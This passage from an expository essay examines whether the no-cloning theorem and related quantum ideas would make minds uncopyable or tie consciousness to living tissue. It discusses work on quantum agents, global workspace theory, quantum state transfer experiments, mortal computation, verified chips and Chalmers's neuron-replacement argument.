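The record is |0⟩ where the option succeeds and |1⟩ where it fails, but the stored qubit is now entangled with the record. If the qubit started as |+⟩, the Hadamard operation should turn it into |0⟩ every time, but now does so only half the time, so the agent would underrate its best option.

A second CNOT restores the stored qubit to a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. It also resets the record to |0⟩, so the agent loses the result of its first evaluation, much as reversing a quantum simulation of a person leaves no trace of her thoughts. If the agent copies the record onto a third qubit beforehand, that qubit stays entangled with the stored one, and the second CNOT no longer restores the original state. The agent can keep a record without changing the stored qubit's state only if that qubit started as |0⟩ or |1⟩.

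If the agent tried both options, U₁ and U₂, at once in a superposition, the resulting state would be proportional to U₁|ψ⟩ + U₂|ψ⟩. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell point out that nothing in this sum shows which result came from which option.

### Choosing the better one

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell argue that even an agent with unlimited perfect copies would fail the third condition. Suppose the agent can leave a qubit alone or flip it, exchanging |0⟩ and |1⟩, and still wants |0⟩. It leaves one copy alone, flips a second, and uses these two test qubits to control what it does to a third. If only the first test qubit is |0⟩, it leaves the third alone. If only the second is |0⟩, it flips the third. If both or neither are |0⟩, it applies an equal superposition of the two actions.

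This works perfectly when the copies are all |0⟩ or all |1⟩. But suppose they are photons polarised at 30 degrees. Leaving one alone gives |0⟩ with probability 3/4, and flipping it gives |0⟩ with probability 1/4. The tests favour leaving the third photon alone with probability 9/16, favour flipping it with probability 1/16 and are tied with probability 6/16. A tie leads to |0⟩ half the time, so the overall fidelity is

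9/16 × 3/4 + 1/16 × 1/4 + 6/16 × 1/2 = 0.625.

The agent would have scored 0.75 by leaving the photon alone without testing anything.

Because quantum operations are linear, an operation that responds correctly to definite test results must respond to a superposition of results with a superposition of actions. This usually leaves the third qubit entangled with the test qubits, so the agent has not carried out one definite action.

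However, the low score comes from testing each option only once. An agent with plenty of perfect copies could test each option on ten photons and use a unitary operation to compare the totals. The totals would favour the better option about 99% of the time, and the fidelity would be almost 0.75. No finite number of tests makes the choice perfect, but people don't choose perfectly either. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell could reply that a system with enough parts to keep such totals would start to decohere by itself and would no longer be purely quantum. Even so, a shortage of copies seems a more serious obstacle than linearity.

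An agent with only one original could make approximate copies. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell judge these inadequate because their fidelity falls towards 2/3 as the number of options grows. They also calculated how four small circuits would perform on 26 different states, and found average fidelities between 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.5 for picking a state at random.

These calculations do not show that imperfect copying limited the circuits' performance. The averages were almost the same with perfect copies as with approximate ones, because the circuits could exploit correlations between the approximate copies. A circuit that tested only one option also did as well as one that compared two. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell say that better circuits may exist, and that approximate copies are entangled with one another, so an agent using them is not really comparing separate models of the world.

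### Does experience require agency?

Physicists often use "agent" much more loosely. FQxI's *The Quantum Agent* describes an agent as anything that observes something, processes the information and acts on it, which includes a simple logic gate. A purely quantum system could be an agent in that sense. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell chose a stricter definition because they are interested in the kind of deliberation people do, which quantum theories of mind and free will also try to explain.

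A more important reply is that experience may not require deliberation. Someone lying still and listening to music is conscious without comparing any actions. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell give three reasons why their result still matters for consciousness. First, people usually base their models of the world on what they experience, so they need to copy information from their experiences. Second, some philosophers hold that agency is part of what consciousness is. Third, deliberating is itself a conscious experience, which is puzzling if deliberation is classical and experience is quantum.

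The first reason is the most persuasive, but it shows only that people can copy some of the information in an experience. The second depends on a disputed view of consciousness. As for the third, a classical process of deliberation might affect a quantum state, and the person might then experience that effect.

### Memory, report and the global workspace

Memory and report raise the same difficulty, although the argument about agency does not cover them directly. A mind needs the same information in two places to remember an experience that is still going on, or to describe an experience without losing it.

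Brodutch and colleagues show what could happen if information were swapped instead of copied, using a thought experiment by Eugene Wigner in which a friend in a sealed room looks at a dot on a screen. Wigner asks what the friend observes, and the friend answers by swapping the state of his memory into Wigner's. Wigner now has the result, but the friend does not remember it. The same would apply to two parts of one brain. If the brain's speech mechanisms received an experience by a swap, the speaker would lose the experience by describing it.

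Brodutch and colleagues compare three ways for a memory to take in a qubit. They measure the agent's remaining uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 2 bits.

| | Uncertainty left | Can the agent share copies of the result? | Does repeating it give the same result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary measurement | 1 bit | Yes | Yes |
| Swap | None | No | No |
| Swap followed by decoherence | 1 bit | Yes | No |

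Photon detectors roughly fit the last row. They absorb the light and amplify the result, which loses the phase but produces a record that anyone can copy.

According to global workspace theory, a leading neuroscientific account of conscious access, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously, such as recognising faces and parsing speech. Information becomes conscious when a network of long-range connections makes it available to all of these processes at once. In *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer*, Libby Heaney points out that broadcasting information this way requires copying it, so it cannot work for unknown quantum states.

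Sharing the state between processes does not solve the problem. Brodutch and colleagues calculate that when two observers try to swap the same qubit into their memories at the same time, each is left with at least 1.08 bits of uncertainty. Any number of observers can do better by all making the same ordinary measurement, which leaves each with 1 bit.

Georgiev, D'Ariano and Faggin could answer that workspace theory explains only which information people can use, not what experience is like. Heaney agrees that the theory explains little about felt experience. They could also say that the workspace broadcasts a classical summary of a quantum experience. Either answer is consistent, but would make the uncopyable part of the experience unavailable to most of the processes people use to think, remember and speak.

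### A workspace without copies

Heaney, an artist with a doctorate in quantum information, asks what a workspace would be like in a system where nothing classical ever emerged. She does not claim that quantum computers are conscious, and she does not intend the model to describe human brains.

The simplest version has one workspace qubit, in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, and several modules, each a qubit in the state |0⟩. A CNOT from the workspace to each module gives

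a|0⟩|00…0⟩ + b|1⟩|11…1⟩.

This is how a CNOT fails to clone a superposition, but Heaney treats the resulting entanglement as a replacement for broadcasting. Suppose the two amplitudes have equal size and differ by a phase φ:

(|0⟩|00…0⟩ + e^(iφ)|1⟩|11…1⟩)/√2.

Each qubit alone behaves like a bit of unknown value. To learn anything about the phase φ, an experimenter must examine all the qubits together. For example, suppose φ is either 0 or 180 degrees, and she measures every qubit along the diagonals. Each result is random, but the number of |−⟩ results is always even if φ is 0 and odd if φ is 180 degrees.

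Heaney describes the phase as globally accessible because it can influence what the whole system does next. In an ordinary workspace, however, each module can use the content by itself. The phase is almost the reverse, because it is divided among the modules so that none of them can read it alone. The modules do share the distinction between |0⟩ and |1⟩, but a classical workspace could broadcast that too.

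Memory in this model consists of correlations that persist and affect what can happen later, rather than stored records. Heaney says that an operation on a single module can neither access the phase φ nor modify the shared coherence. Such an operation cannot access the phase, but it can shift φ for the whole system by changing the phase of the module's own |1⟩ state.

In the classical theory, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden switch to widespread, self-sustaining activity. A finite closed quantum system does not generally settle into a stable pattern like this, so Heaney replaces ignition with an increase in entanglement. In her two-qubit example, the correlation rises smoothly from 0 towards 2 bits as the coupling between workspace and module gets stronger, though larger systems can have sharper transitions.

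Heaney admits that the model cannot show what it would be like to be such a system. She speculates that, without records, it would have no mental pictures or stories, and that any meaning in its experience would lie in relations between its parts, not in representations of the world.

If such experience is possible, it is hard to see how anyone could have evidence of it. The subject could not keep a record of having had an experience, and an outsider would have to make a measurement to get a report, so the system would no longer be closed.

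### Minds that keep classical records

Most quantum theories of consciousness describe a mind that is partly classical. In the theory of D'Ariano and Faggin, long-term memory is classical, and most of the body's operation uses classical information that never enters experience. Signals from the senses and memory influence how the quantum state changes. Each change also has a classical outcome, which they identify with an act of free will. Such a mind could deliberate using its classical records, even though they are incomplete.

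Adlam, McQueen and Waegell reply that defenders of a hybrid mind must explain how its two parts exchange information and what the quantum part contributes. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, for example, a collapse leaves the microtubules in a definite state that the brain could copy. But if the experience is the collapse itself, different experiences might end in the same state, and a memory made by copying that state would not record which experience had occurred.

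They also present a dilemma for anyone who thinks that microtubules do the deliberating. If the microtubules receive information in an unknown basis, they cannot copy it. If the basis is known, they can copy the information and deliberate successfully, but then the quantum computation seems redundant.

Contrary to the second half of this dilemma, the quantum part of a mind could be useful without cloning anything. A quantum computer can start and finish with ordinary bits and still use superpositions in between to solve some problems much faster than any known classical method. Similarly, a hybrid mind could copy a classical model of the world, run a quantum computation on each copy and compare the answers.

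But someone who knew the starting bits and the operations could prepare the same quantum states again, just as Alice could make more photons from her slip of paper. The mind would need quantum information that came without a description, such as Aaronson's freebits, for its states to be uncopyable. It could use an unknown state to influence one decision, but it could not keep that state intact to use again for the next.

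## Does being uncopyable tie a mind to its material?

Even if nobody could copy a mind because it depended on unknown quantum states, such as Aaronson's freebits, that mind would not necessarily be confined to the brain where it arose, or even to living tissue. The no-cloning theorem does not prevent an unknown state from moving from one carrier to another.

### Moving a state into another material

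Physicists have moved qubits between carriers in the laboratory. *An Elementary Quantum Network of Single Atoms in Optical Cavities* (2012) describes an experiment that transferred an arbitrary quantum state from a single atom to the polarisation of a photon, sent the photon through an optical fibre, and transferred the state to a distant atom. The average fidelity was 84%. Measuring the first atom and using only classical information about the result to prepare the second would have given an average fidelity of at most 2/3.

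The sender and receiver can also be made of different materials. Maring, Farrera and colleagues (2018), in *Photonic quantum state transfer between a cold atomic gas and a crystal*, moved a qubit from a cloud of cold rubidium atoms into a crystal. The atoms emit light at 780 nanometres and the crystal absorbs it at 606, so a converter changed the photon's wavelength twice. The photon carried the qubit as a superposition of arriving early and arriving late. After the crystal had stored it for about two millionths of a second, the qubit's fidelity was 85.8%.

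That figure covers only the successful attempts, about one in a thousand. The experimenters could keep trying because they prepared the state themselves. Someone moving an unknown state could not retry, because losing the photon would mean losing the only instance of the state.

Teleportation reduces this risk, because the sender can wait until an entangled pair is ready before committing the state. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Heralded ion-atom entanglement in a hybrid quantum network*, entangled a single calcium ion with a cloud of rubidium atoms four metres away. Detectors signalled each success, about once every 30 seconds. The entangled state had a fidelity F of 75%. Teleporting a qubit through such a pair gives an average fidelity of (2F + 1)/3, or about 83%, if every other step works perfectly.

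Superconducting circuits, which many quantum computers use, are harder to connect because they work with microwaves instead of light. *Toward Scalable Heterogeneous Quantum Networks* (2026) reviews several kinds of device that convert microwave photons into optical ones and back while preserving their phase. *Microwave-to-Optical Quantum Transduction of Photons for Quantum Interconnects* (2025) describes experiments that used such devices to turn the excitation of a superconducting qubit into a single optical photon. Transferring a quantum state all the way from a superconducting circuit to a trapped atom is still a proposal, which *Resonator-assisted quantum transduction between superconducting qubits and trapped atomic systems* (2025) sets out.

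Biological molecules can also hold qubits. In *A fluorescent-protein spin qubit* (2024), researchers controlled a qubit in a yellow fluorescent protein that human kidney cells had produced. They had to cool the cells to about −98 °C, and the signals matched those from purified protein outside cells. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026) reports that related proteins show magnetic resonance in living cells at room temperature, but leaves open how long coherence would last in more complex biological settings. The protein is therefore one of many possible carriers, and it can hold a qubit outside a living thing.

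None of these experiments involved anything as large or warm as a brain, and extracting an unknown state from living tissue might never be practical. But the difficulty would come from noise and loss, not from the no-cloning theorem.

### Does non-fungible information need living tissue?

Non-fungible information looks more promising for someone who wants to tie minds to brains, because only systems with a certain type of physical property can carry it. However, nonliving things such as gyroscopes and clocks also have the required properties.

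In a recent experiment, machines exchanged information of this kind. Engineers control a superconducting qubit by sending it microwave pulses whose phase, or position in the wave's cycle, must be correct relative to a reference oscillation. Besides a description of the pulse in bits, the receiver needs an oscillator synchronized with the sender's.

In *Universal two-qubit control across dilution refrigerators via a 10-km coherent optical link*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent the oscillation itself. They converted the pulses into light in one refrigerator and sent them through 10 kilometres of fibre to another, along with a reference beam from the same laser. Disturbances in the fibre affected both beams almost equally and largely cancelled. At the far end, a photodiode combined the beams into a microwave pulse with the right phase. Using only pulses sent this way, Ma and colleagues entangled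 two qubits in the second refrigerator with a fidelity of about 81%.

Glass fibre and semiconductors can therefore carry non-fungible information. Living things carry some too, such as the handedness of the amino acids in their proteins, but quartz crystals also come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Non-fungible information would single out living tissue only if experience depended on a physical property unique to that tissue. Nobody has identified a reference frame based on such a property. Even the set level that controls a bacterium's swimming is a number that a thermostat could store.

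### Copying a mind and building another

Even if nobody could copy or move an existing mind, engineers might build a new one of the same kind. The no-cloning theorem does not forbid this. A lamp produces photons in unknown polarisation states without copying any of them.

A child's brain grows without taking on the quantum state of either parent's brain, yet the child is conscious. If the brain's quantum states make her conscious, then states of the right kind must arise whenever suitable matter has the right organisation. An engineer would need to reproduce that organisation in suitable matter, but wouldn't need to copy a particular quantum state.

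The machine she built might then be as unique as a person. If it took in freebits from ancient starlight and used them in its decisions in a way that nobody could separate from the rest of its thinking, then by Aaronson's standard nobody could copy or predict it, even though it contained no living cells.

Engineers could still study brains to learn what organisation to build, although the research would be harder because measuring a brain disturbs its quantum state. Researchers could take different measurements on many brains and look for what the brains have in common, much as physicists work out a state by measuring many systems that share it. The features that make a brain conscious must be present in billions of different people, so researchers would not need the details of any one person's state.

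### Simulating a state and having it

A classical computer can simulate any quantum computer, but the resources required grow exponentially with the number of qubits. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, explain that storing the state of N qubits at full precision takes 2ᴺ⁺⁴ bytes, because each of the 2ᴺ amplitudes takes 16 bytes. For 32 qubits, this is 64 gibibytes, which a large workstation can hold. For 50 qubits, it is about 18 million gigabytes, more than their supercomputer had. They simulated 50 qubits by storing each amplitude in two bytes and spreading the amplitudes across 16,384 processors.

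Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so 100 qubits would take about a million billion times as much as 50, but an experience of only 12 qubits, the size considered earlier for a glimpsed scene, would fit in 64 kibibytes. Simulations also need far fewer computing resources when there is little entanglement, and De Raedt and colleagues mention specialised methods that have handled some circuits of up to 100 qubits. The difficulty of simulating a quantum brain therefore depends on how much entanglement survives in it.

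However accurate the simulation is, the supercomputer does not contain 50 qubits in the state it simulates, and physical tests can show the difference. If Alice and Bob each hold one photon of an entangled pair, their measurements can violate a Bell inequality while they are too far apart to signal to each other. If each of them has a computer with a complete description of the pair instead, the computers cannot produce those correlations without exchanging signals. Alice also could not use the description to teleport a qubit. Anyone can copy the numbers in the computer's memory, so the simulation lacks the property that is supposed to make minds unique.

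This makes it clear what it means to say that a simulated quantum mind would be missing something, but it doesn't show that the missing part matters to experience. That depends on whether experience is more like the simulated calculator or the simulated hurricane.

If a quantum computer simulated a brain's quantum states, its qubits could have the same amplitudes and entanglement, and their states would be just as impossible to copy. But the simulation would not reproduce physical quantities such as mass and electric charge. This could matter in Penrose's theory, because a few superconducting qubits would not have the gravitational energy of a billion displaced proteins. A machine that displaced enough mass might have that energy, whatever the mass was made of.

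### What a quantum requirement would exclude

Campero and colleagues classify objections to digital consciousness by level and degree. Level 1 objections concern a system's outputs for each input, level 2 objections the procedure it follows, and level 3 objections its physical make-up. The degree is how much an objection rules out. A degree 1 objection challenges computational functionalism but leaves digital consciousness possible, a degree 2 objection implies that digital consciousness is difficult to achieve, and a degree 3 objection implies that it is impossible.

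Claims about quantum minds fall in different places in this scheme. The table shows how Campero and colleagues classify four objections and what each would imply for two kinds of machine.

| What consciousness requires | Level and degree | Classical computer | Quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems that no algorithm can solve | Level 1, degree 3 | Excluded | Excluded, if it runs only ordinary quantum algorithms |
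| A computation that takes classical computers far too long | Level 1, degree 2 | Excluded in practice | Allowed, if a fast quantum algorithm exists |
| Actual quantum computation | Level 3, degree 1 or 3 | Excluded | Allowed |
| The closely interwoven processes of a living brain | Level 3, degree 2 | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The first row covers Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. Ordinary quantum algorithms would not meet its requirement, because a classical computer with enough time and memory can compute everything they do. A machine built to exploit the kind of collapse Penrose proposes might meet it.

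In the third row, the degree is 1 if a quantum computer counts as digital and 3 if it doesn't. Under either definition, a laptop doesn't meet the requirement, but a suitable quantum computer could.

Someone who accepts the requirement could still be a computational functionalist in a broad sense, by holding that the right quantum computation is enough for consciousness whatever carries it out. The requirement would then limit which kinds of computer could be conscious, but they would not have to be made of biological material.

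### A quantum AI without backups

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Quantum AGI*, consider what quantum physics would mean for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can handle a wide range of problems and environments. They distinguish the program from the hardware, each of which can be classical or quantum. A classical program can run on either kind of hardware, and classical hardware can simulate a quantum program. They are mainly interested in the fourth combination, a quantum program on quantum hardware.

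They compare it with AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a classical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI plans by copying its entire history into spare memory and exploring possible futures from there. An agent whose beliefs were an unknown quantum state could not do this. Perrier and Bennett list several other things it could not do:

- It could not back up its beliefs or reproduce itself exactly.
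- It could not read its own program, edit the text and write it back.
- It could not learn an unknown state in its surroundings from a single instance, and would need many identically prepared systems.

These limits apply only to unknown states. Perrier and Bennett note that quantum machine learning commonly updates parameters stored as ordinary numbers outside the quantum state. Engineers can copy those numbers and use them to prepare the same quantum states on another machine. They could also keep a record of every operation and measurement, as Eve did when she gradually copied a quantum brain. Whether a quantum AI could be backed up would therefore depend on its design, particularly on whether it kept taking in unknown quantum states.

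Perrier and Bennett also argue that measurement threatens a quantum agent's identity over time. Different earlier states can lead to the same result and the same later state, so the agent cannot recover the state it was in before it measured itself. In their model, a classical agent can record an observation of itself without losing its original state. But an ordinary computer also loses information about its past whenever it overwrites its memory, and people forget most of what happens to them without becoming someone else.

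If a quantum AI of this sort is possible, nobody could copy it. Its owners could still move it to new hardware by teleportation, at the risk of losing it on the way.

### Programs that die with their hardware

Software can be inseparable from its hardware for reasons unrelated to quantum states. Kleiner (2024) recounts in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a system that learns by using the peculiarities of its own hardware, such as variations in how its parts connect. The parameter values it learns are useful only on that device. Hinton calls this mortal computation because what the system has learned dies with the hardware. An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that it can run on another machine after the first one breaks.

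*Mortal Computation* (2023) includes the argument that artificial general intelligence may need this kind of computation. Kleiner makes a claim about consciousness, which he bases on computational functionalism itself:

1. If computational functionalism is true, there is some computation that every system capable of feeling pain can carry out.
2. A program is a combination of basic instructions, so any system that can run the program can also carry out those instructions.
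3. Some conscious animals cannot carry out the instructions of any computer.
4. So the computation in step 1 is not a program.

Programmers can write a program for any Turing computation, which is one that an idealised digital computer could carry out. Kleiner concludes that consciousness is not a Turing computation and must be a mortal one.

Step 2 is doubtful because the same reasoning would imply that addition is not a program, since a mechanical adding machine can add but cannot carry out a computer's instruction set. Kleiner distinguishes a computation from the function it computes, so he could answer that the adding machine and the program compute the same function through different computations. But if computations differ whenever their basic steps do, a functionalist has little reason to accept step 1. She thinks very different systems can share the computation that matters, so she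 must be describing it in less detail.

Kleiner also points out a limit to his result. An immortal computation might be able to realise a mortal one, in which case an ordinary AI could still be conscious. He says this depends on details of mortal computation that researchers have yet to work out.

Mortality alone gives a computation weaker protection against copying than the no-cloning theorem does, although it ties a program more closely to one device. Kleiner suggests two readings of Hinton's mortal computation. It may simply be a Turing computation that no outside programmer fully knows. A sufficiently good scanner could then find the missing details, and someone could build a second device with the same peculiarities. Or it may make essential use of physical properties that no Turing machine has. Even then, classical properties such as the thickness of a wire could be measured.

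It does not tie the program to living tissue. Hinton's own example is a piece of hardware that engineers could manufacture.

### A theorem about verified chips

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, reach a similar conclusion about today's AI with a different argument, which starts from how manufacturers test computer chips. Engineers check a chip's design before production and test the chip itself afterwards to make sure its computations follow a specification exactly. For example, electrons sometimes tunnel through barriers inside a transistor, and the design has to stop this from changing the result.

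Their argument also uses the idea of dynamical relevance. Consciousness is dynamically relevant if a conscious system changes over time in a way that differs from what a theory without consciousness would predict. They illustrate the idea with a car. A theory that ignores the car's load will predict its motion wrongly when there is a heavy box in the boot, so the load is dynamically relevant. The colour of the seats is not. The argument is then:

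1. Verification prevents or suppresses anything that would change a chip's computations.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI is conscious, something changes the AI's computations.
3. AIs run on verified chips.
4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AIs are not conscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig's formal proof addresses the objection that consciousness might affect the electrons in a chip without affecting its computations. It assumes that whether an AI is conscious depends only on its computations. If the electrons could follow the ordinary laws and produce the same computations, the AI would have to be conscious in that case too. This contradicts dynamical relevance, which implies that no conscious system follows the ordinary laws.

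Kleiner and Ludwig say they have not established dynamical relevance, but they give reasons to take it seriously. Scientists study consciousness through what people say and do and through brain recordings. If consciousness made no difference to any of these, the data could not be evidence about it.

The formal version of the assumption is much stronger than this reasoning supports. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that all the relevant theories without consciousness agree with a single fundamental one, which they say can for practical purposes be quantum theory. They then prove that if consciousness is dynamically relevant at any level, it is relevant at the fundamental level too. So the particles in every conscious brain must depart from what quantum theory predicts. The box in the boot changes how the car moves, but a physicist who included its atoms in her calculation would still predict the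 motion correctly. If consciousness is a physical process in the brain, it could affect what people say in the same way, and the theorem would not apply.

If the assumption is true, consciousness cannot be what makes an AI say it is conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig accept this consequence. They think verified quantum computers would probably be ruled out too, unless consciousness is related to quantum measurement, which might allow consciousness to have an effect.

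The theorem excludes a verified chip because engineers have prevented it from departing from its specification. Verification also gives the chip something like Aaronson's clean digital abstraction layer, which makes its software easy to copy, but the proof doesn't depend on copying. Hardware not verified in this way would escape the theorem, even if it were made of silicon.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

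The philosopher David Chalmers argues for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one by one with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour would stay the same. If her experience faded along the way, she would still sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever, and she would be badly wrong about her own mind although nothing had interfered with her reasoning. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that her experience would not fade.

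The argument assumes the replacements are possible. Campero and colleagues report an objection by the philosopher Rosa Cao, who points out that neurons do much more than receive and send electrical pulses. They respond to many chemicals, in ways that vary from place to place and depend on their history, and they constantly modify their own connections. A device that did all this might have to be very similar to a neuron.

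Alfredo makes a related point on the Effective Altruism Forum, using the example of a lens. A lens can transform an image into the pattern of spatial frequencies it contains in about 0.3 nanoseconds, while a personal computer might take a couple of seconds. A camera and a computer could replace a lens working alone, but they would be far too slow to replace one of many lenses interacting in real time. The lens also has no separate units to replace, because every point in the final pattern depends on light from the whole image. Alfredo suggests that the brain's electric fields may work in a similarly holistic way. A commenter replied that functionalists could include the fields among the functions that a replacement has to preserve. A lens made of a different glass would also work, so the example rules out some materials but doesn't show that only one is suitable.

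How well the argument works against a quantum requirement depends on what the quantum states do. Suppose each neuron contains a quantum state that makes up part of the person's experience but has no effect on when the neuron fires. Silicon devices could then reproduce her behaviour without the quantum states. A defender of the requirement would have to accept Chalmers's implausible case, in which her experience disappears and she never notices. Georgiev's theory already has much the same difficulty, because it makes part of experience impossible to report reliably.

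If instead the quantum states affect firing, and states in different neurons are entangled, a classical device could not take over one neuron's share of the entanglement. A network of such devices could still imitate the correlations by exchanging signals, since light crosses a brain in less than a nanosecond and a neuron takes far longer to fire. But the network might need an exponentially large memory, and the surgeons could not start it in the right state because they could not read that state from the brain. The devices would not be exact replacements, so Chalmers's argument would not apply.

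It would apply to quantum devices, each of which could take over its neuron's state by a swap. Doing this one neuron at a time need not break the entanglement. *Quantum state transfer and entanglement distribution among distant nodes* describes a scheme for moving the states of many atoms to another location, one pair of atoms at a time, while preserving the entanglement among them.

After the last swap, the person would behave as before and all the quantum states would still be present, but her brain would contain no living neurons. Someone who thinks experience requires quantum states would have no reason, on that ground, to think she had lost hers. Chalmers's reasoning would then support the view that a quantum computer could be conscious. The no-cloning theorem does not rule out these swaps, though surgeons may never be able to perform them.

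### Premises that would tie minds to living tissue

Even if a mind cannot be copied, concluding that only living tissue can support it requires two more premises, and the no-cloning theorem supports neither. The first is that every possible mind, not just the human kind, must have the relevant quantum states, not just simulate them. The second is that only living tissue can have those states in the way that experience requires.

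The second premise could be true because experience depends on the intrinsic nature of particular substances, such as carbon. Campero and colleagues mention this possibility but suspect that defenders of a biological view would more often say that carbon is better to build with. Its bonds are stronger, and its oxides are gases. A silicon duplicate of a human that breathed oxygen would have to exhale silicon dioxide, which is a solid. But if carbon's advantage is practical, another material could in principle do the same job.

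Experience might instead require being alive. Some philosophers and biologists hold that only systems that create and maintain their own parts can be conscious. This would exclude today's computers, including quantum ones, because they do not repair or rebuild themselves. It would not necessarily exclude an artificial organism that did. This view does not depend on quantum physics, since it would exclude a laptop whether or not anyone can copy an organism's state.

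A third possibility is that experience depends on history, as the authorship of a painting does. Perhaps a conscious being must have grown and developed, or must belong to a line of organisms that evolved. A machine would then lack experience because of how it came to exist. A brain assembled from ordinary living cells would lack it for the same reason, so this premise would tie minds to an origin rather than a material.
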